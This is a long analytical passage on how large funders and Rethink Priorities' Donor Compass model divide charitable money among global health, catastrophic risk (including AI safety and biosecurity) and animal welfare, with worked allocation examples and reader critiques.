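Davis says his argument does not defeat itself, though it is philosophical, because he objects only to high confidence, especially on questions that few people have studied for long. He also denies that his view makes all charities equally good. A charity that saves fewer lives per dollar than another with the same aims is worse on any sensible method. He doubts comparisons between the best options in different causes.

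People who reject moral facts may reply that they needn't be morally uncertain. Someone who has thought carefully about whether creating happy people matters, and concluded that it doesn't, may see this as a decision about their own values, with no hidden answer to hedge against. Davis thinks this reply works only if "anything goes" in ethics, which would also allow a person to care about nobody more than a mile away. That doesn't seem to follow, because people can hold considered values without thinking that every set of values is equally good. Such a person has less reason to divide their money between worldviews, though they would still be uncertain about facts.

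The experiment shows how much the methods disagree, but not that they are equally credible. If a method lets an unfunded project reverse the ranking of two others, many people would discard it, and its results would then give them no reason for doubt. Davis himself likes MEC on the whole. His argument is strong against someone who is certain of MEC, but weaker against someone who has compared the methods and found most of them badly flawed.

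A donor who is unsure which method to use faces the original problem again. Suppose the donor has equal credence in proportional splitting, Nash bargaining and MEC with the longtermist multiplier. Averaging the three allocations gives about 17% to health, 33% to pandemics and 50% to AI. But this averaging is itself proportional splitting, applied to methods instead of worldviews. Davis takes the uncertainty as evidence for diversifying, though he leaves the full argument to others.

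### The case for diversifying

Coefficient Giving has faced this choice for a decade. Karnofsky (2016) set out its approach in *Worldview Diversification*, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, and began with the case against splitting a budget between worldviews. At the time, GiveWell estimated that malaria nets bought a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages seemed to produce the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for each cent spent. Anyone who valued those years equally would think the campaigns 10,000 times as good, and the two causes would be about equal only if a hen's life had a value within a narrow range. On this argument, one worldview is probably a far better guide than the others, so a funder that wants to do the most good should bet on its best guess. It doesn't need to diversify as an investor does, because it can't go bankrupt by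 being wrong.

Karnofsky replied that a large funder runs out of good opportunities. He guessed that, in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one grant does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. If ten equal grants do twice as much good as one, giving all ten to the best worldview would do 10 units of good. Giving one to each worldview would do 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units.

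Under the same assumption, however, the best split is unequal. If returns diminish at that rate throughout, it gives about 53% of the money to the best worldview and 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. If the best worldview were 1,000 times as good as the others, it would get more than 99.9%. The argument works only when worldviews are fairly close in expected value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He thought they were roughly in the same range, partly because he doubted the calculations that put one far ahead. Someone who accepts the longtermist figures from the earlier sections would disagree that they are so close.

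Karnofsky's other main argument treats worldviews as people with different values. Ten such people could agree, before knowing which of them will become rich, that whoever does will split the money equally among everyone's favourite causes. Karnofsky assumes that a tenth of the money does half as much good as all of it, so the rich person would give up half the good they could have done by their own standards. If the whole fortune does 2 units of good, the agreement replaces each person's one in ten chance of 2 units, an average of 0.2, with a certain 1 unit.

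Working in several causes also has practical benefits. A funder that already has staff in a field can expand there quickly if its views change, and it can advise donors whose values differ from its own.

### Fair shares and bargains

By 2018, Open Philanthropy was planning to divide its money into separate budgets, each with its own measure of success. One would aim to improve the long-term future, one to help people in the near term, and one to help both people and animals in the near term. Staff pictured the worldviews as parties with different goals. Each worldview would start with a share that reflected its credibility, and one with much more at stake could get a somewhat larger share, though not as large as under MEC.

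The parties could also make deals, such as giving the longtermist pot more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be above some level, and less if it was below another. Staff also considered *fairness agreements*, which the parties would have made before anyone knew which causes had the best opportunities. Under such an agreement, the longtermist pot would get a larger share if catastrophic risks turned out to be surprisingly large and neglected, even if the parties had made no actual deal.

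Dividing a budget between worldviews can lead to different grants than using a single measure. Suppose campaigns for hens produce the equivalent of 5 healthy human years per dollar, and GiveWell's charities produce one year per $500. A rare opportunity then arises to treat a disease, providing 2 million healthy years for $1 million. At 2 years per dollar, this is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the hen campaigns. A funder using a single measure would turn it down, while one with a separate budget for each worldview would fund it immediately. Open Philanthropy found the second response more appealing.

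It expected to give at least half of its available money to the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations. The 10% came from its board members' wish to do some giving that obviously helped people in need, rather than from a formula. Most of them also worried that without such giving they might deceive themselves about their more ambitious projects. The plan also set aside at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research.

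### Where the money goes now

In its current statement, Coefficient Giving keeps the separate worldviews but discusses bargaining less. The four are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. It divides money mainly by how credible it finds each one, because it doubts that they can be compared on one scale. It thinks even saving a life today can't serve as a common unit, because people with different worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It calls this position controversial and publishes no formula for the shares. It says it might change its approach if one worldview came to seem overwhelmingly better.

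Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). It made more than $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals (Coefficient Giving, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025*, 2026).

The latest sums are much larger:

| Area | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion | 2026 |
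| GiveWell's core grants | $1.5 billion | 2027 |
| GiveWell's expanded malaria grants | $2 billion | 2027–2028 |
| AI safety, security and field-building | on track for over $1 billion | 2026 |
| Biosecurity | over $150 million | 2026 so far |

*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces new funding from Coefficient Giving, bringing its three-year commitment to $4.5 billion. In July, Coefficient Giving called its $1 billion for 2026 a one-off surge, but four months later it promised more for 2027. Not all of this money has become grants yet. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth $373 million.

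These changes are much faster than any plausible change in moral credences. The funder originally planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which GiveWell said would probably be a little over 10% of the funder's giving. Giving $1 billion instead would have raised that share to roughly 40% if nothing else had changed. Reid attributes the increase mainly to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, wanting to give faster. Giving early should also help charities grow in time to use the money the funder expects from other donors.

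Wealth from AI may also pay for malaria nets directly. Coefficient Giving has pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

The 2026 allocation looks more like proportional splitting than Nash bargaining. Health and AI each get about $1 billion, while biosecurity, the compromise cause in the worked example, gets perhaps a seventh as much as either. This split could still be right if biosecurity has fewer good grants available or scores below 0.5 on both views. The worked example also does not account for diminishing returns.

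### Inconsistent trade-offs

Separate budgets can leave both worldviews worse off than they need to be. Suppose a pandemic grant narrowly misses the standards of both the health budget, which counts only lives saved soon, and the catastrophe budget, which counts only reductions in extinction risk. Both teams reject it, although its combined benefits might exceed those of the last grant either team made. The simplest remedy is for each budget to pay half. In the worked example, sharing the cost of pandemic prevention raises both scores from 0.5 to 0.7.

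Budgets that change from year to year can cause a similar loss. In this example, the last $100 million spent on health averts 1 million DALYs each year. The last $100 million spent on AI removes 0.3 basis points of risk in the first year but only 0.1 in the second, because the AI budget has grown. The funder implicitly values a basis point at 3.3 million DALYs in the first year and 10 million in the second. It could have moved $100 million from health to AI in the first year and the same amount back in the second. If we ignore interest, this would have averted the same number of DALYs and removed another 0.2 basis points of risk.

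One reply is that funders learn about their budgets over time, so if nobody could have known in the first year how much money would arrive in the second, the missed exchange is visible only with hindsight. The missed exchange is harder to excuse when a funder expects its budget to grow, as Coefficient Giving now does. A better remedy is to give each worldview a stock of money to spend or save, so that its standard can be evened out over time. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan worked this way, with a separate test in each pot for whether to give now or later.

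Staff may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work, so moving $100 million to those teams a year earlier might not have funded the best grants on their lists.

Coefficient Giving also replies that if worldviews share no scale, a budget doesn't reveal how many DALYs a basis point is truly worth, so the funder has no exchange rate to apply consistently. It accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. This is a reasonable answer to a critic who says the exchange rate is wrong. But it doesn't justify a division of money that is worse by both worldviews' standards than another available one, because that comparison doesn't require a common scale.

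### Why a small donor may concentrate

Most reasons for diversifying depend on the size of the budget. A funder with $1 billion uses up the best opportunities in a cause as it spends, but a donor with $1,000 doesn't noticeably change how much good the next dollar does. If that donor uses MEC and thinks AI safety is slightly better than bed nets, all $1,000 should go to AI safety. A small donor also has no teams in several fields to maintain and little time to study them all. Coefficient Giving says smaller donors, or those with more conviction, can sensibly focus on one area.

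A donor who wants the world's money divided between worldviews may still have reason to give to only one cause. The 2026 figures are $1 billion each for health and AI and $150 million for biosecurity. If we ignore all other funders, a donor who thinks the right division is 40% each for health and AI and 20% for biosecurity would want biosecurity to have $430 million, which is $280 million more than it has. This donor should therefore give the whole $1,000 to biosecurity. Splitting it in those proportions would send 80% to health and AI, which already have more than the donor thinks they should.

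The donor in the worked example could also give everything to pandemic prevention as a compromise between worldviews, without being sure of either. Other donors may prefer to split a small gift because they want to act on all their values. They lose little by splitting if they think the causes are about equally good, but much more if they think one does a hundred times as much good as another.

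## One model applied to all three causes

Coefficient Giving sets separate budgets for its causes, so it can avoid comparing them all on one scale. Rethink Priorities has twice tried to make that comparison. Its 2023 model simulated particular projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and estimated how much good each did per dollar. The results for AI work depended on very rare outcomes. Duffy's work in the same research programme showed that a donor's attitude to risk could also reverse the ranking.

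The 2026 model goes further by dividing a budget. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched it in May with two ways to use it. The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and splits them as the model recommends. Donor Compass is a short online quiz that applies the model to the user's own moral and empirical assumptions.

### How the model scores a fund

The model compares eight funds that each make their own grants. Two work on global health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which tries to reduce lead poisoning. Sentinel Bio works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy runs one fund for AI safety and another for nuclear weapons policy. The other three help animals. Rethink Priorities would like to compare individual programmes but doesn't yet have the staff to assess a wide range of them.

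For each fund, researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more. They use the fund's own data when available and otherwise rely on existing research or expert opinion. Simulations produce a range of possible results. For health funds, these are years of life saved, years of disability averted and doublings of one person's income for a year. For catastrophe funds, they are expected years of life saved. The researchers divide each result into six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years.

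A worldview supplies a moral weight for each kind of result and a discount factor for each period. One kind of result then adds this much to a fund's score:

moral weight × sum over the six periods of (result in the period × discount factor for the period)

*How the Donor Compass model works*, a walkthrough by Rethink Priorities, applies the model to data from 31 March 2026. Its first imaginary donor is risk-neutral, cares about people in every time period and gives animals no weight. A year of life has a weight of 1, a year of disability averted 0.8 and an income doubling 0.3. The table shows the years of life saved by GiveWell's fund.

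| Period | Years of life saved | Discount factor | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276.3 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 12,892. Less disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to 20,024.

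According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, the results are per $1 million. GiveWell's fund therefore saves a year of life for about $77 before discounting, close to the $82 per healthy year calculated earlier for nets in Nigeria.

### What a risk-neutral donor would fund

The catastrophe funds score far higher because preventing extinction saves all later generations. Their results beyond 500 years are around 10^32 years of life. After the discount factor of 0.10, the biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10^31, the nuclear fund 1.11 × 10^31 and the AI fund 1.10 × 10^30. This donor gives the full $10 million to Sentinel Bio.

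GiveWell would score higher than the biosecurity fund only if the discount factor for the last period fell from 0.10 to about 2 × 10^−28, and this calculation ignores any good the fund does in earlier periods. The researchers largely assume a time of perils, and they must also assume that the future could be vast. If $1 million reduces extinction risk by as much as in Duffy's middle scenario, the biosecurity score implies an average of about 10^37 future lives. That is ten times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a civilisation that fills the Milky Way.

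The low score for AI is more surprising, since the longtermist estimates discussed earlier mostly ranked AI ahead of pandemics. In this model, the biosecurity fund scores ten times as high as the AI fund, which gets nothing even when the budget rises to $100 million.

The walkthrough allocates that larger budget in steps of $10 million. At each step, the money goes to the fund with the highest score after allowing for diminishing returns. Sentinel Bio gets the first $10 million. This lowers its returns enough that the nuclear fund, which was only 1% behind, gets the second. After ten steps, Sentinel Bio has $60 million and the nuclear fund has $40 million. The AI fund would receive money only once both funds' returns had fallen by about 90%.

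This is weak evidence against AI safety as a cause. The ranking of the three catastrophe funds depends on how much extinction risk the researchers attribute to each cause and how much of that risk they think each fund can remove. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* home page says that the split among the three deserves less confidence than the rest of the allocation.

### Discounting the best outcomes

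The walkthrough's second donor has the same moral weights and discount factors but distrusts the most optimistic results. A setting called "Continuous Upside Skeptical" gives full weight to every outcome up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, an outcome at percentile p has the weight:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is about 22% at the 98th percentile and 1% at the 99th, and the model sets it to zero from the 99.9th percentile up. The model then divides the weights by their average, about 0.98, so that they average 1. With this one change, the whole $10 million goes to GiveWell.

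| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy (Longview) | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI safety (Longview) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell loses only about 1% of its score, because its best plausible results aren't much better than its typical ones. The catastrophe funds score as harmful on balance. Rethink Priorities says this is because the most likely outcome is then slightly harmful. But the formula can produce a negative score even when the most likely outcome is no effect, because it shrinks the largest gains but counts the largest losses in full.

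Suppose 2% of simulations end in a gain of 1,000, 1% end in a loss of 100 and the rest end in neither. The expected value is 20 − 1, or 19. Under the formula, the gains keep only about 3.5% of their weight, so the 20 shrinks to 0.7 while the loss of 1 remains, giving a score of about −0.3. The next table shows how much this score depends on the details of the rule.

| Treatment of extreme outcomes | Score |
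|---|---|
| Full weight for all | 19 |
| Gains discounted from the 97.5th percentile | −0.3 |
| Gains discounted from the 99th percentile | 12 |
| Gains and losses discounted equally | 0.7 |

Rethink Priorities calls the 97.5% threshold a judgement call and says that another threshold would have given different results. The choice to apply it only to gains seems more important to me. Suppose a project has a 0.05% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.01% chance of causing it. All its gains lie above the 99.9th percentile, so they are ignored, while the possible harm counts in full. The sceptical donor would reject the project even though it is five times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it.

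The optimiser's curse is a reason to discount estimated gains more heavily than estimated harms. But the estimates of harm are also guesses, and nobody has shown that they are more reliable.

The AI fund's sceptical score, after undoing the division by 0.98, is about −2.65 × 10^31. Its risk-neutral score is positive, so the discount must have removed gains of about 2.76 × 10^31. The fund's expected harms are therefore at least 96% as large as its expected gains, compared with at least 4% for biosecurity. If the researchers had estimated the AI fund's gains 4% lower, even the risk-neutral donor would have thought it harmful.

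That is a very thin margin for an estimate of this kind. The 2023 model needed billions of simulations to produce a stable average for AI work, while the 2026 estimates use thousands to millions, so the positive sign could be partly due to chance. It also depends on the researchers' assumption about how often AI safety work backfires, which nobody has measured.

Other settings penalise harm directly. One multiplies every loss by five, which would also make the AI fund's score negative. Another gives less weight to gains as they get larger and more weight to losses as they get larger. The most cautious setting both discounts the best outcomes and multiplies losses by five.

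### Combining the two donors

Most people wouldn't be certain of either donor's view. The walkthrough assigns 80% credence to the sceptical view and 20% to the risk-neutral view, then divides $10 million in two different ways.

Under proportional splitting, each view controls its own share of the money, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets everything because its average score is about 1.8 × 10^30 (0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 minus 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29), while GiveWell's is 19,842.

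As Rethink Priorities comments, the 80% credence in the sceptical view makes no practical difference under MEC. Other credences could, because the sceptical view's negative scores are astronomically large too. If credence in the risk-neutral view fell below about 4.4%, the biosecurity fund's average would turn negative and GiveWell would get the whole budget. For the AI fund, the threshold is about 96%, so a donor with 90% credence in the risk-neutral view would still avoid that fund.

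With $100 million and 70% credence in the risk-neutral view, proportional splitting gives Sentinel Bio $40 million, the nuclear fund $30 million and GiveWell $30 million. The sceptical view's share does not depend on the numbers calculated under the risk-neutral view.

The full model calculates an allocation under each method, then averages the allocations, weighted by the credence given to each method. If a donor gave the two methods equal credence in the 80/20 case, GiveWell would get 40% and Sentinel Bio 60%. Rethink Priorities says it prioritizes bargaining methods, such as Nash bargaining, so that one extreme view can't dominate the budget.

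### What changed between May and November

The launch version used 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods. By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had cut the methods to six and rebuilt several inputs.

| Input | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in later periods | One discount factor per period | Separate factors for wash-out and cluelessness |
| Effects of advanced AI on other work | A discount on all funds outside AI safety, 40% by default | A separate multiplier for each fund |
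| Distrust of high estimates, and attitude to risk | Combined in one setting | Separate settings |
| Future people | Included in years of life saved | Counted separately, as years of life "enabled" |
| Unit of value | A year of human life | A year lived with disability |
| Animals | A weight for each species | A probability of moral status, and a weight if they have it |

The wash-out factor accounts for effects that fade and for the possibility that the future is smaller than the researchers assumed. Like the cluelessness factor, it takes a value from 0 to 1 for each period, and a value of 0 excludes that period.

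Counting future people separately is an important improvement. At launch, a donor with a person-affecting view could exclude future people only by discounting distant periods, as if the donor's objection were a lack of evidence. Duffy had admitted that the discount factors handled this badly. Such a donor can now give no weight to years of life "enabled" and still trust long-range forecasts.

Separating scepticism from risk aversion also helps, because a donor can have either without the other.

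The old 40% AI discount had little research behind it. Davis said he chose the figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. The discount covered both the chance that an AI catastrophe would cut other benefits short and the chance that AI would make today's charities irrelevant. A uniform discount can't change how health and biosecurity rank against each other, since it applies equally to both. On the walkthrough's scores, even a 90% discount would leave the biosecurity fund at 1.12 × 10^30, just above the AI fund.

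The new multipliers can differ between funds and can exceed 1, for example if AI speeds up a fund's research. The model handles extinction from AI separately. Davis had suggested that biosecurity might deserve a smaller discount than other work, because some routes to an AI catastrophe involve pathogens, which protective equipment would help against.

### The recommended split and the first payments

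Rethink Priorities published its launch allocation as a chart, last revised on 18 May 2026, and the main figures here come from readers' comments. Two days after that revision, Chris Leong put the animal share at 46%. In August another reader said that animal welfare received 2.5 times as much as human welfare. If the split didn't change in between, global health received about 18% and catastrophic risks about 36%. The August reader said about a third of the fund went to AI risk, but may have meant all catastrophic risks. These figures are rough and apply to the launch version, and the November model may recommend a different split.

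Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that Rethink Priorities has since made its first payments, distributing more than $700,000 according to the split recommended at the time. If that was the launch split, about $130,000 went to global health, $250,000 to catastrophic risks and $320,000 to animals.

The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million, nearly 300 times the size of the first round, and the best split depends on the budget. In the walkthrough, for example, a risk-neutral donor gives $10 million to one fund but divides $100 million between two. A fund with $700,000 that copies the $200 million split may be paying for some second-best options while the best ones could still use more money.

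Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a "megadonor's" larger sum, so donors should consider the best way to split that sum. This makes more sense if many other donors follow the same plan. If they don't, the fund's money is added to whatever those donors have already chosen, and the best use of $700,000 may be to fill the largest gap, as with the small donor in the previous section.

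### Why animals get so much

Leong doubted that a 46% share for animals was sensible when AI might soon transform the world, and the August reader thought humans should get more than animals. Rethink Priorities says the share is large because animals greatly outnumber people, some programmes help very many of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Davis added that raising the AI discount to 90% barely increases the AI fund's share. The weights given to animals matter more. In the walkthrough's last scenario, worldviews that value animals have 40% of the credence, and their whole $40 million share of the $100 million goes to animal funds. Sentinel Bio gets $27 million, the nuclear fund $18 million and GiveWell $15 million. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that the quiz has no option between giving animals no value and giving a shrimp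 0.1% of a human's weight, although many reasonable values lie in that gap. Davis agreed that more low options could be useful and said users can enter their own weights in the advanced mode.

### Who chose the inputs

Nick Laing, a reader who praised the work, worried about the researchers' backgrounds. He asked the AI model Claude to rank their past interests and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He argued that this matters in a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices.

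Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that this is why his organisation publishes its assumptions. He also said Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Rethink Priorities' health staff gave feedback on the model. Critics from all three camps had accused the team of favouring the other two. Davis asked Laing to name a specific input that was wrong.

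Laing had some excuse for the list, since he took it from the website's page for the Worldview Investigations Team, and Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from that group and one other. His broader point still holds after Davis's reply. Outsiders can check a published weight for chickens much more easily than they can notice a fund or an effect that the researchers never considered. A second group building its own model would be a better check than counting backgrounds, and both men said they would welcome one.

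Money is another possible source of bias. Six of the eight funds belong to organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities, which has also done paid research for GiveWell. Rethink Priorities discloses its funders and clients and says its cost-effectiveness analyses are independent, although it uses data from the funds and consults their managers about diminishing returns.

### The weight on effects beyond 500 years

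Clara Torres Latorre asked whether the model would be very sensitive to any weight above zero for the last period. Duffy confirmed that it can be, but her main defence was that the launch version doesn't rely on one answer. Five of its 14 worldviews, which together have 30% of the credence, ignore everything more than 100 years away.

How well this works depends on the aggregation method. Under proportional splitting, those five worldviews control 30% of the budget. Under MEC, they have almost no influence, because scores that leave out the far future (about 20,000 for GiveWell in the walkthrough) are negligible next to scores of around 10^31.

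Duffy also mentioned adding a discount like Bernard's, which shrinks predictions more the further ahead they are. The walkthrough's factor of 0.10 is about what Bernard's formula gives at 561 years, but the model applies the same factor to year 501 and year one million. Bernard's formula gives about 0.00006 at one million years. Even with that factor applied to the whole period, the biosecurity fund would still score above 10^27. A discount like Bernard's would make the model more realistic, but it wouldn't change a risk-neutral donor's choice between biosecurity and health.

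She also accepted that the time of perils hypothesis might be wrong. Risk could stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and she hoped to include such paths later. Until then, she suggested that sceptics set the last two periods to zero in the advanced mode.

The walkthrough has no example of a risk-neutral donor who does this. Such an example would be useful because it would test whether catastrophe work can beat bed nets on the lives of people alive now and their near descendants. In the published scenarios, the catastrophe funds either win by an enormous margin or score below zero.

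### Average data for marginal choices

The Cross-Cause Fund is meant to decide where the next dollar goes, but some of its data describe past spending. In a discussion of the first payments, Grilo asked about Rethink Priorities' estimate for The Humane League, a charity that campaigns to free hens from cages. The estimate combined two sources. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that each dollar helped 11 hens, with a range of 2 to 44, while The Humane League reported 2 hens per dollar over 2015–2024.

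Duffy explained that she had multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15 because its report hadn't counted how much the campaigns sped up reform, then cut the result by 70% because new money probably does less good than past spending. Averaging this with the other estimate gave about 10 hens per dollar. She called the 70% a rough guess. She agreed that the marginal figure is the one that matters, but said the best estimates she could find were averages.

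Grilo pointed out that the evaluator's estimate was also an average, so it should probably be cut too, though perhaps by less. Cutting it by the same 70% would lower the combined figure from about 10 hens per dollar to 5.

Global health may have a similar problem. The model's $77 per year of life is close to the cost of a good net campaign, but GiveWell has since lowered its bar to 6x. A grant at that bar, with the same mix of benefits as the Nigerian nets, would cost about $208 per year of life. If donations to GiveWell's fund now pay for such grants, the fund's score should fall by more than half. The sceptical donor would then choose the lead fund, which was only 14% behind, unless the lead fund's estimate had the same flaw.

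For the risk-neutral donor, halving the biosecurity fund's score would still leave it about 10^26 times as high as GiveWell's, so a correction of this size would not change how those two rank. It would, however, put the nuclear fund first.

### The missing sensitivity analysis

At launch, Duffy said a detailed analysis of how the inputs affect the allocation would appear soon, but Rethink Priorities was still preparing it in November. The organization does say that beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness, and that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can redirect a lot of money.

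Some limits of the model would be hard to test by changing one number at a time. It treats diminishing returns as a general fall in effectiveness and does not distinguish a lower chance of success from a higher chance of backfiring. The AI fund's expected gains and harms nearly cancel, so that distinction could determine whether its last million dollars helps. The model also leaves out indirect effects and how one funder's grants change what others do.

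The most useful test for these three causes would vary the chance that AI work backfires, the percentile at which gains start to count for less, and the credence given to each aggregation method. In the walkthrough's examples, changing any one of these can move a whole budget, and the first two are largely guesses.
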